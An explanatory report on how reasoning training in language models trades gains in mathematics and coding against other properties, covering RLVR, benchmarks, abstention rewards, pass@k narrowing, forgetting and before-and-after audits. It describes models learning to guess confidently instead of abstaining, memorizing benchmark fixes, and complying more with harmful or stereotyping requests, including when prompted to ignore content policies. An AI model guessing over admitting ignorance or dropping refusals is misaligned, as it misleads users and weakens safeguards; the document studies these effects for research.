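# Capability Tradeoffs in Frontier Reasoning Models and How They Are Tested

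## Reasoning models and what counts as a tradeoff

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before giving a final answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. Many leading models now work this way, and some have a thinking mode that turns this reasoning on or off. Reasoning models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics, science and programming, but they can be worse at other things. For example, one may guess where an older model would have said it didn't know, or overlook a simple formatting request. How much the training itself causes such losses is an open question, and the word "tradeoff" covers several different situations that call for different evidence.

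### How developers make a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts a neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. The developer then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses about a million such examples and finishes with a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

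That last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In the older method, a second model trained on preferences between answers scores each reply. RLVR replaces that model with an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with a known solution. *Tulu 3* reported that a small amount of RLVR improved mathematics while maintaining performance on other tasks.

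The Chinese company DeepSeek then used a very large dose. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took a base model, skipped instruction tuning and trained it only on problems with checkable answers. The preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), spells out the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer, and for putting the working between the right markers. The training algorithm then computes how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

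advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 are correctly formatted. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the right attempts a little more likely and the wrong ones a little less likely, then repeats this with more questions. After 10,400 such steps, the model, called R1-Zero, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its workings had grown much longer without any reward for length. The reward didn't cover tact, caution or clear prose either, and R1-Zero's workings were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, some of them on ordinary requests, to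 produce the model it released as R1.

Distillation is the cheaper way to build a reasoning model. A developer collects worked solutions from a strong reasoning model and trains another, usually smaller, model to imitate them. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists several distilled models, including s1.1-32B, which started as the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Distilled models are convenient for research because anyone can compare the model before and after training. Developers who use large-scale reinforcement learning seldom publish the intermediate versions.

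The research group Epoch AI compared o1 with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, and estimated that reasoning training improved scores on mathematics and science tests by roughly as much as ten times more pretraining computation would have. Across a wider set of benchmarks, reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher than their ordinary counterparts on most, and showed essentially no improvement on about 10%. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which is where reasoning models excel.

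### What the headline benchmarks measure

A training step's target capability is the ability it is meant to improve. Developers usually report it as a score on a well-known benchmark, and two benchmarks have been especially common.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark's 500 tasks come from resolved bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, and must edit the code without seeing the tests that will grade the edit. Some of those tests failed before the human repair and must now pass. Others passed both before and after that repair and must still pass, which catches edits that break something else. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks, with three reviewing each one, and eliminated 68.3% for vague descriptions, unfair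 tests or other faults.

GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 198 four-option questions, so guessing earns 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the larger set of 448 questions they come from. On that full set, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled outsiders got 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. Diamond contains the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders did not. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI, another testing company, has stopped adding new models to its *GPQA Diamond* because it considers the test saturated.

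GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point, and a model's score depends partly on which questions happened to be included. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. If the test were repeated many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals computed would contain the model's true success rate. For a model that scores 85%, the simplest formula gives a range of about 80% to 90%. A one-point drop between versions is therefore weak evidence that the model got worse.

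### What else the model should still do well

A protected property is anything the model did well before and ought to do well afterwards. Seven come up repeatedly in connection with reasoning models:

- Factual caution: getting facts right, and abstaining (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") when it has no good answer.
- Instruction following: doing exactly what the user specified. In one case that Zhao and colleagues describe, a model understood the request, planned a sensible answer and then failed because it slipped an extra "the" into a closing phrase the user had dictated.
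- Safe refusal: turning down harmful requests without turning down harmless ones that resemble them.
- Variety of output: offering different ideas or solutions over repeated attempts.
- Tact: fitting tone and length to the person and the occasion.
- Consistency: giving the same answer when only the wording of the question, or the run, has changed.
- Readable reasoning: a working that a person can follow and check.

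Automatic checks work much better for some of these than for others. A program can verify that a reply ends with a given phrase, but judging tact requires people or models, both of which have biases.

Concern about such losses is older than reasoning models. In the late 1980s, researchers found that a neural network trained on a second task could abruptly lose its ability to do the first, and named this catastrophic forgetting. In the early 2020s, the phrase "alignment tax" came into use for the drop in ordinary test scores that sometimes followed training a chat model to be helpful and harmless. With reasoning models the concern is largely reversed, because training targets ability and could weaken good conduct. In 2025, researchers began to audit these models for losses in conduct as well as in general skill; the study by Zhao and colleagues is an early example.

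### A definition of a hidden drop

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, a study of models that train on their own graded attempts, offers a definition precise enough to apply. Treat a model as a list of scores between 0 and 1, and a training step as a list of changes to them, δ. Name one score as the target, name a set of others as protected, and fix a tolerance ε. The step causes a hidden drop if

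δ(target) > 0, and δ(j) < −ε for at least one protected score j.

Lin's illustration is a change to the training of a programming model:

- target, share of problems solved at the first attempt: +0.06
- protected, diversity of solutions: −0.04

This is a hidden drop with a tolerance of 0.02 but not with a tolerance of 0.05, so whoever sets the tolerance decides part of the result. The choice of protected scores matters as much. Lin points out that someone has to pick them in advance, and nobody will notice a loss in a property that wasn't listed.

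Small losses can also add up. If each round of training that raises the target lowers a protected score by μ on average, T rounds lower it by μT. If each round lowers the score by 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.02, no single round counts as a hidden drop, but ten rounds lower the score by 0.10. Leading models go through many rounds, so comparing a model only with its previous version can miss a slow decline.

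Lin's definition is stronger than the accompanying evidence. Lin tested the trained models on programming problems in another computer language and on non-English prompts, and reports that the gains did not carry over. But the comparison doesn't include the same model before training, so it can show that an improvement failed to spread but not that performance fell.

The definition also leaves out causes. In the strict sense, a tradeoff is a drop in one capability that has the same cause as a gain in the target capability. Two scores moving in opposite directions are some evidence of a tradeoff, but they don't show that the changes share a cause.

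### Five things that look like a tradeoff

When one score rises and another falls, the cause can be a measurement artefact, suppression, an avoidable side effect, a choice of emphasis or a true limit. A single drop may have more than one of these causes. It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check.

A measurement artefact is a change in the score without a matching change in the model. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model that knows the science can score below random guessing. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, upgrading the tools, environments and token limits in February 2026 also raised scores significantly when the group re-ran existing models. Researchers can check whether the test caused a drop in score by keeping the model fixed and seeing whether the drop disappears when they change the grader,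 the prompt or the set-up.

A gain in the target score needs as much scrutiny as a drop elsewhere. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the human-written fix or details of the task text for some tasks, which means this material was in the models' training data. It also reports that 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. If a higher target score comes from memorized answers, it is not the result of a tradeoff, and any drop elsewhere needs another explanation.

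Suppression is a drop in what the model does by default, while the ability itself survives. The sign of suppression is that an instruction restores the behaviour without new training. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in their audit. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, s1.1-32B scored 37.34, against 77.26 for the chat model it came from. When the researchers replaced its long reasoning with a short summary and had it answer from that, the score rose by about 60%, to roughly 60 points. More than half of the loss therefore came from how the model used its reasoning, not from abilities erased by training. However, GPT-4o wrote the summaries, so its own ability may account for some of the recovery.

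When a drop survives both checks, the next thing to vary is the training. An avoidable side effect disappears under a different recipe that keeps the gain. DeepSeek's intermediate models give an unusually clear view of this, with the usual roles swapped. The company wanted to make R1-Zero more readable and better at following instructions, and in the first stage of that repair, called Dev1, the mathematics suffered. These are the percentages that Guo and colleagues report:

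| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |

The final model, R1, beat R1-Zero on both instruction following and mathematics, although the first two columns of the table suggest a tradeoff between them. Guo and colleagues attributed the tradeoff to the small dataset they used at that stage. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and the table doesn't show whether a different training recipe would have closed that gap.

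In a choice of emphasis, unlike a side effect, the developer knows about the tradeoff and accepts it. For example, DeepSeek tried to stop its model from mixing languages by rewarding it for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports experiments in which this slightly lowered performance, but the company kept the reward because it made the reasoning readable. Identifying a choice of emphasis requires evidence that the two scores move in opposite directions as the developer adjusts a single setting, and a record that the developer saw this and chose a value. Outsiders testing a closed model usually have neither, and they cannot tell from scores alone whether the developer chose the tradeoff or overlooked it.

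A true limit means that nobody could have both properties with the same resources. One counterexample refutes a claimed limit, while failing to find one supports it only weakly, though the support grows as people try more recipes and more varied ones. In the GPQA Diamond results from Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up brevity for accuracy. It scored 79.55% with thinking off, using about 2,000 tokens a question, and 85.86% with thinking on, using about 10,500. The later GPT-5.6 Sol was not bound by that tradeoff, scoring 95.20% with about 4,800 tokens. But it may have taken far more computation to train, so anyone who claims a limit, or claims to have refuted one, has to state whether they are holding fixed the computation spent on training, the length of the working, or the price of an answer.

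## Why training on hard problems could make something else worse

Reasoning training raises scores on problems with checkable answers, but it could make other properties worse in at least four ways. The reward may favour guessing. The model may settle on fewer kinds of solution, or lose skills that the training leaves out. The developer may also have less time and money for everything else. Each of these would produce a different pattern of losses, and there is a serious counterargument to each.

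### Rewarded guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)c. Answering beats abstaining whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is 9 points, the threshold is 90%. If there is no penalty, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

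A model that knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly will score about 64, with 36 errors, if it guesses on all 40. A model with the same knowledge that declines to guess will score 60 with no errors. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the guesser first. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the guesser would drop to about 28 and the cautious model would stay at 60. Any penalty above one ninth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

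*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a test grades answers only as right or wrong, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the answer is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including GPQA and SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know".

The reward used in training can have the same effect more directly. In RLVR as DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, a wrong answer and an abstention both get an accuracy reward of zero. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a question and only one, a lucky guess, is right. The group formula gives the lucky guess an advantage of +3.87 and every other attempt −0.26, whether it was a confident wrong answer or "I don't know". If none of the 16 is right, every advantage is zero, so the model still doesn't learn to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly.

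Training on hard problems is predicted to make a model abstain less and give more wrong answers where it lacks knowledge, while its accuracy holds steady or rises. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that right-or-wrong rewards often have a similar effect, making models worse at judging how likely they are to be right and more prone to incorrect answers in subjects outside the training.

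The best counterargument is that the scoring is at fault, and developers can change it. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If one of two attempts abstains and the other is wrong, the abstention now gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. But a fixed reward of this kind can make a model abstain too often, and *KARL* (2026) describes training runs that collapse in this way. Whenever a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining gets a positive advantage. Once every attempt in a group abstains, the rewards no longer vary and learning stops. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question, using the group of attempts to estimate the model's confidence. This method achieved the best abstention scores in five of six categories on a dedicated benchmark,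 with no loss of accuracy.

Damani and colleagues take another route, which is to have the model state its confidence after reasoning and to score that too. They add a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Subtracting that gap from the reward for correctness gives an expected reward of

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its actual chance of success, p, where the reward equals p². The model therefore does best by being right more often and stating its chances accurately. A guess with a 10% chance of success scores 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, and −0.63 if it states 90%. In the experiments, accuracy and calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success) improved together.

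A conflict remains if the model must decide whether to answer without knowing how heavily errors will be penalized. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" moved models between higher accuracy and fewer false answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for errors in each question. A single model could then be best at every penalty level, because it could guess when a user wants a best guess and abstain when unsure if a user wants only reliable facts.

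Developers were grading ordinary chat models on right-or-wrong tests long before reasoning training, so rewards for guessing can explain why a reasoning model guesses more than its predecessor only if the newer training encourages guessing more strongly. That is plausible but needs to be measured.

### Narrowing

A model can become more likely to solve a typical problem at the first try while the range of problems it can ever solve shrinks. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

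pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Here is a benchmark with just two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training has more than doubled the model's first-try score but left it unable to solve problem B. Whether this matters depends on how many tries people give the model. The trained model scores higher with up to three tries, but the original does better with four or more.

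RLVR can produce this pattern because the model learns from its own attempts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, work out how the training changes the model's preference for each possible next token. In a simplified setting, the expected change for a token v is proportional to

π(v) × [(1 − π(v))A(v) − Σ π(u)A(u)]

where π is a token's current probability, A is its advantage, and the sum runs over all the other tokens u. The factor π(v) at the front means that a token the model almost never picks will barely move, however good it is. Probabilities must also add up to 1, so strengthening a familiar successful approach takes probability away from the alternatives, including equally good ones.

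The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher with one try per problem, but the originals overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. In one training run, the first-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the score with 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell.

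With so many tries, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning for the hardest grade-school math problems each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that RLVR made existing solutions easier to reach without adding new ones. Distillation raised the score at every number of tries, which they attributed to new reasoning patterns from the teacher. They left open whether much more RLVR would change the result.

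Other work soon found cases where training expanded what a model could solve. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-reading model to find its way through mazes. The original model solved none of the harder mazes, even with 512 tries, while the trained model solved about 10% of those with two turns. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how improving existing skills can bring new problems within reach. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will do so about once in eight. The model could already do each step some of the time, so whether it has gained a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

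Yao and colleagues propose that both sides are right about different stages of training. At first, the model increasingly favors approaches that already work, and the range of problems it can solve may shrink. Once it is almost certain to use those approaches, their probabilities have little room to grow, and a rare but better approach can become more likely when the model happens to try it. On this account, longer training could widen the range of problems the model can solve.

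In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through the same set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model's average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation is that most of the training went into problems the model could already solve. If one of eight attempts is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is so close to 1 that further training cannot raise it. That training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. By the end, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts accounted for 64.3% of the training weight, up from 16.0% at the start.

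The same study found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though more went from solvable to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method matched or beat the original at 256 tries on all four benchmarks they tested, so most of the narrowing was an avoidable side effect. The refined method's first-try scores also rose well above the original's, but were roughly 1 to 2.5 points below those of the best competing method.

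A problem labeled "unsolvable" may be one the model solves very rarely. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it will fail all of 256 tries about 77% of the time. Some apparent gains and losses may therefore be small changes in a very low success rate.

RLVR doesn't always narrow a model. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through its training and found that pass@1 on grade-school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They measured pass@256 on only 128 problems, so its increase amounts to three problems and is weak evidence of expansion.

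The dispute has therefore moved on from whether RLVR can widen a model's range. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still argues that without outside exploration, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the original model contains. But preservation is one of those outcomes, and the choice of training problems strongly affects which one occurs. Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters working on mathematics. Pass@k also measures only variety that helps a model find a correct answer, so it cannot show whether the model's stories or business ideas have become more alike.

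### Forgetting and drift

Some narrowing is a kind of forgetting. During an RLVR run, a model can master a problem early and fail it later. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies such problems and has the model revisit them. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replaying a model's earlier successful solutions during training better preserved its success over many tries.

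The larger worry is damage to skills that were never in the training mix. A neural network uses many of the same internal weights for different skills. Training adjusts those weights to improve the reward, and a reward that covers only mathematics doesn't penalize changes that damage other skills. If this is right, losses should be largest in skills far from the training material, should tend to grow as the model moves away from its starting point, and should shrink when the developer puts the missing material back.

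Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They trained it on reasoning problems alone, then tried several forms of replay, which means mixing in material for general skills. Two of their benchmarks show the main pattern, with LISA testing whether the model can pick out the right region of an image and MMMU-Pro testing reasoning in many academic subjects:

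| Training | LISA | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.13 | 25.55 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 33.87 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.18 | 31.91 |
| Replay and a penalty for drifting | 65.08 | 29.59 |
| Replay, adaptive weights | 67.24 | 34.15 |

Reasoning-only training lowered the LISA score by more than seven points. Equal-weight replay restored those points but reduced the MMMU-Pro gain by about two points. Adding a penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour (fourth row) reduced the reasoning gain further and protected the LISA score no better than replay alone.

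The adaptive method, which Phan and colleagues call RECAP, gave the best result on both benchmarks. It tracks how quickly and steadily the model is improving on each training goal, then shifts weight away from goals the model has already met. For example, the model learned the required answer format within about 50 steps, so emphasizing it further was wasted. With the weights adjusted, the apparent conflict between the two benchmarks disappeared.

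Reasoning-only training also did much less general damage than the LISA result suggests. Scores rose on seven of the nine benchmarks, including from 50.82 to 62.45 on VizWiz, which tests question answering about images. The only other drop was about one point, on a test of reading text in images.

Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting the open model Nemotron 3 Super to new tasks while mixing in some of its original training data. The developers also had the unmodified model answer chat and instruction prompts, with and without reasoning, and trained on those answers. Outside developers can use the original data only if the model's developer has published it, but anyone who can run the original model can use it to generate replay data.

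The main argument against forgetting as a general explanation is that reinforcement learning seems to cause less of it than imitation does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares the two by measuring how far the trained model's output probabilities move from the original's, a quantity called KL divergence. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts reached the same performance on a new task while moving less, probably because reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already gives, while imitation trains it towards someone else's answers.

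*RL's Razor* also found that this distance predicts how much a model forgets. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, but the correlation between distance and forgetting across its models and datasets was only 0.52. That corresponds to about 27% of the variation, so distance is probably only part of the explanation.

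Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found a similar contrast in the models' skills. They tested five skills separately in versions of the Qwen3 models: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Reinforcement learning kept these skills fairly balanced, while imitation tended to strengthen one or two and push others below their starting level. If this holds generally, forgetting is a greater danger for distilled models than for those trained mainly with RLVR. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the recent evidence, but more tentatively, stating only that reinforcement learning "may" cause less forgetting.

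Safe refusal is a special case because a model may keep the relevant knowledge but stop acting on it. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 chat models to imitate 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, none of which contained anything harmful. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

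To find out why, the researchers looked at the models' internal activity, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with a compliant reply, and recorded the activity for both. They took the average difference between the two as the "safety direction" in each layer of the network, and calculated a "reasoning direction" the same way from correct and incorrect solutions. In the middle and later layers, the two directions pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.13 in magnitude (0 means unrelated, and 1 means along the same line). Training that moved a model towards better reasoning would therefore tend to move it a little away from refusal.

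Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. But a classifier meant to predict refusals now did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models could still detect harm but no longer reliably acted on it.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training whenever activity shifts along the safety direction:

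loss = imitation loss + γ × average of (shift along the safety direction)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. It brought harmful compliance down to 10.0% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger one. Scores on GPQA were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after the same training without the penalty. In the smaller model, penalizing seven layers failed because the shift persisted in later layers, and the researchers had to extend the penalty to fourteen.

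This mechanism is possible, but the evidence for it is narrow. The effect did not meet the researchers' criteria in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in models from two other families, or when they trained the smallest model on a different set of mathematical solutions. In that smallest model, the shifts along the safety direction also varied in sign from layer to layer and almost cancelled out, which doesn't fit a steady movement away from refusal. The training also barely improved reasoning. GPQA scores fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose by about two in the larger one, so the safety losses are clearer than any gain in reasoning.

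### Limited effort

A model can also get worse at something because the developer's resources are limited. Training data, computing power and staff time that go into mathematics are not available for tact or instruction following. A new release can therefore be better at mathematics but worse at these other skills than the last one, even if the abilities don't conflict inside the model.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort for each release. For the first release, it puts 50 into mathematics and programming and 50 into conversation. For the next, it starts from a new base model and divides the effort 80 to 20. The new model is better at mathematics and worse at conversation. The mathematical training did not harm its conversation, and another 30 units would restore its conversational ability without making it worse at mathematics. How the developer divided its effort caused both changes,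 so this meets the strict definition of a tradeoff.

Neglecting conversation does more harm in this example because the developer started from a new base model, which has to learn much of its conduct again. If the developer had continued training the old model, its conversational ability would at worst have stayed the same, unless the training also caused forgetting. Users instead compare an old model that was carefully trained for conversation with a new one that received less of that training.

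If this explanation is right, the drop should depend on the developer's priorities and disappear when those change. Extra training on the neglected property should also restore it without lowering the target capability. DeepSeek's R1 is at least consistent with this, since further training improved its instruction following without a lasting drop in its mathematics performance.

This explanation can fit almost any drop, and outsiders can rarely check it because leading developers seldom publish how they divide their data and staff time. It also assumes that effort is scarce and already well used, which the training experiments give some reason to doubt. By the end of the run that Chen and colleagues studied, well over half of the training weight was on problems the model had nearly mastered. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, replacing equal weights with a better division of emphasis improved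 both reasoning and image skills. If ordinary training wastes that much effort, a developer may be able to protect other properties without losing much performance on the target skill. It may be harder to make better use of staff attention than of computing power.

### Why reasoning might help instead

The same training might improve protected properties, because a model that reasons before answering can catch its own mistakes. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one. Spelling the word out helps because models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count.

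Instruction following could benefit in the same way. A reasoning model can list the user's requirements, draft a reply and compare the two before the user sees anything. It could also recall the developer's policy on a sensitive subject and check whether a request really falls under it. That might make its refusals more accurate than those of a model that answers immediately and has to commit to a response in its first few words.

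Whether the written reasoning serves this purpose depends on what the training rewarded. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained could still recognize harmful requests, so in principle they could have reasoned their way to a refusal. Yet their harmful replies were concentrated among those with extended thinking. Longer reasoning can also be unnecessary. When Phan and colleagues rewarded a model for thinking before it picked out part of an image, it soon cut its reasoning from several hundred characters to almost none.

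Checking helps most when a model can compare its answer with the request or with information it has already learned. For example, it can count the letters in a word or check that a response ends with the phrase the user dictated. By contrast, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one of their own birthdays and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If the model had never learned the date, no amount of reasoning could have produced it. Reasoning could still have helped the model detect that it lacked the answer, but training that gives no reward for saying so would have favoured a guess.

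## Experiments that compare a model before and after reasoning training

Several groups have tested open models before and after reasoning training, which should show whether the training makes a model guess more, refuse less or forget other skills. Some models got much worse and others only slightly worse, and the models that declined most were not always the ones that had improved most at mathematics.

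### What the design controls for

Suppose a chat model scores 70 on a test of instruction following, and the reasoning model made from it scores 50. Both have the same architecture, pretraining and instruction tuning, so these cannot explain the 20-point drop. Comparing two successive commercial releases does not rule them out, because the releases may differ in all three. A before-and-after experiment is therefore the strongest evidence that reasoning training causes a drop, provided that nothing else changes.

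Other things often change along with the reasoning training. Reasoning models write far more than chat models, so a limit on reply length can cut them off before they answer. Further training of any kind might also harm performance. A third model, given the same amount of extra training on ordinary material, would separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of extra training in general.

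A comparison can also use the wrong "before" model. Many researchers compare models that others have published instead of training their own. For example, two studies differ on the starting point of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it as starting from a base model specialized in mathematics. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a general chat model of the same size. If the first study is right, the reasoning model never had that chat model's instruction tuning, so some of what it appears to have lost may be something it never learned.

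Most of the evidence comes from small models because researchers need the versions from before and after training, and enough computing power to run both. Kini and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters but lacked the resources to test any with 70 billion, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Zhao and colleagues could not identify the starting model for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that its developer trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

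### Six kinds of conduct

Kini and colleagues compared ten reasoning models with five chat models. Three of the ten, the s1.1 models, imitate a curated set of worked solutions. Four are DeepSeek's distilled models, which imitate R1. The researchers class the other three as products of reinforcement learning: DeepScaleR-1.5B and two versions of Qwen3-4B. They tested six areas:

- Toxicity: the model continues 1,200 provocative sentence openings, and an automatic rater scores the result.
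- Stereotyping: the model responds five times to each of 3,460 prompts, and another model judges whether the responses are discriminatory.
- Ethics: the model labels 1,000 short and 1,000 long descriptions of someone's behaviour "wrong" or "not wrong".
- Privacy: the prompt contains personal details of five people, and the model should not disclose them.
- Unfamiliar facts: the model answers news questions from 2023, and from late 2025, after its training data ended.
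- Safety: the model should refuse harmful requests. Only the distilled models took this test, and their safety score was 20%, against 80% for the chat models.

The study's headline averages for most areas compare every group of reasoning models with the same pool of chat models. This can mislead, because the chat models differ a lot among themselves. Comparing each reasoning model only with its own counterpart gives these averages, in per cent:

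| Measure | s1.1 models | DeepSeek's distilled models | Reinforcement learning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 24.0 → 41.9 | 20.0 → 20.3 | 9.7 → 31.4 |
| Stereotyping, told to ignore content rules | 1.8 → 6.9 | 1.8 → 8.8 | 2.0 → 11.2 |
| Private details leaked after examples of refusing | 31.6 → 82.7 | 27.9 → 5.1 | 14.1 → 14.0 |
| No verdict on short ethics questions | 0.5 → 82.7 | 0.7 → 32.0 | 0.0 → 15.8 |

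In the study's own averages, the s1.1 models show the largest rise in toxicity. When matched pairs are compared under neutral instructions, the reinforcement learning group shows the largest rise, at almost 22 points. DeepSeek's distilled models show no change on average because increases in two models offset decreases in two others.

Stereotyping gives the most consistent result. When the instructions told the model to ignore content policies and human morals, without naming a group to attack, the rate rose in all eleven pairs tested, though by one point or less in three of them. With neutral instructions, nearly all the increase came from the smallest models. DeepScaleR-1.5B went from 16% to 43% and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16% to 39%, while every larger reasoning model stayed at 2% or below.

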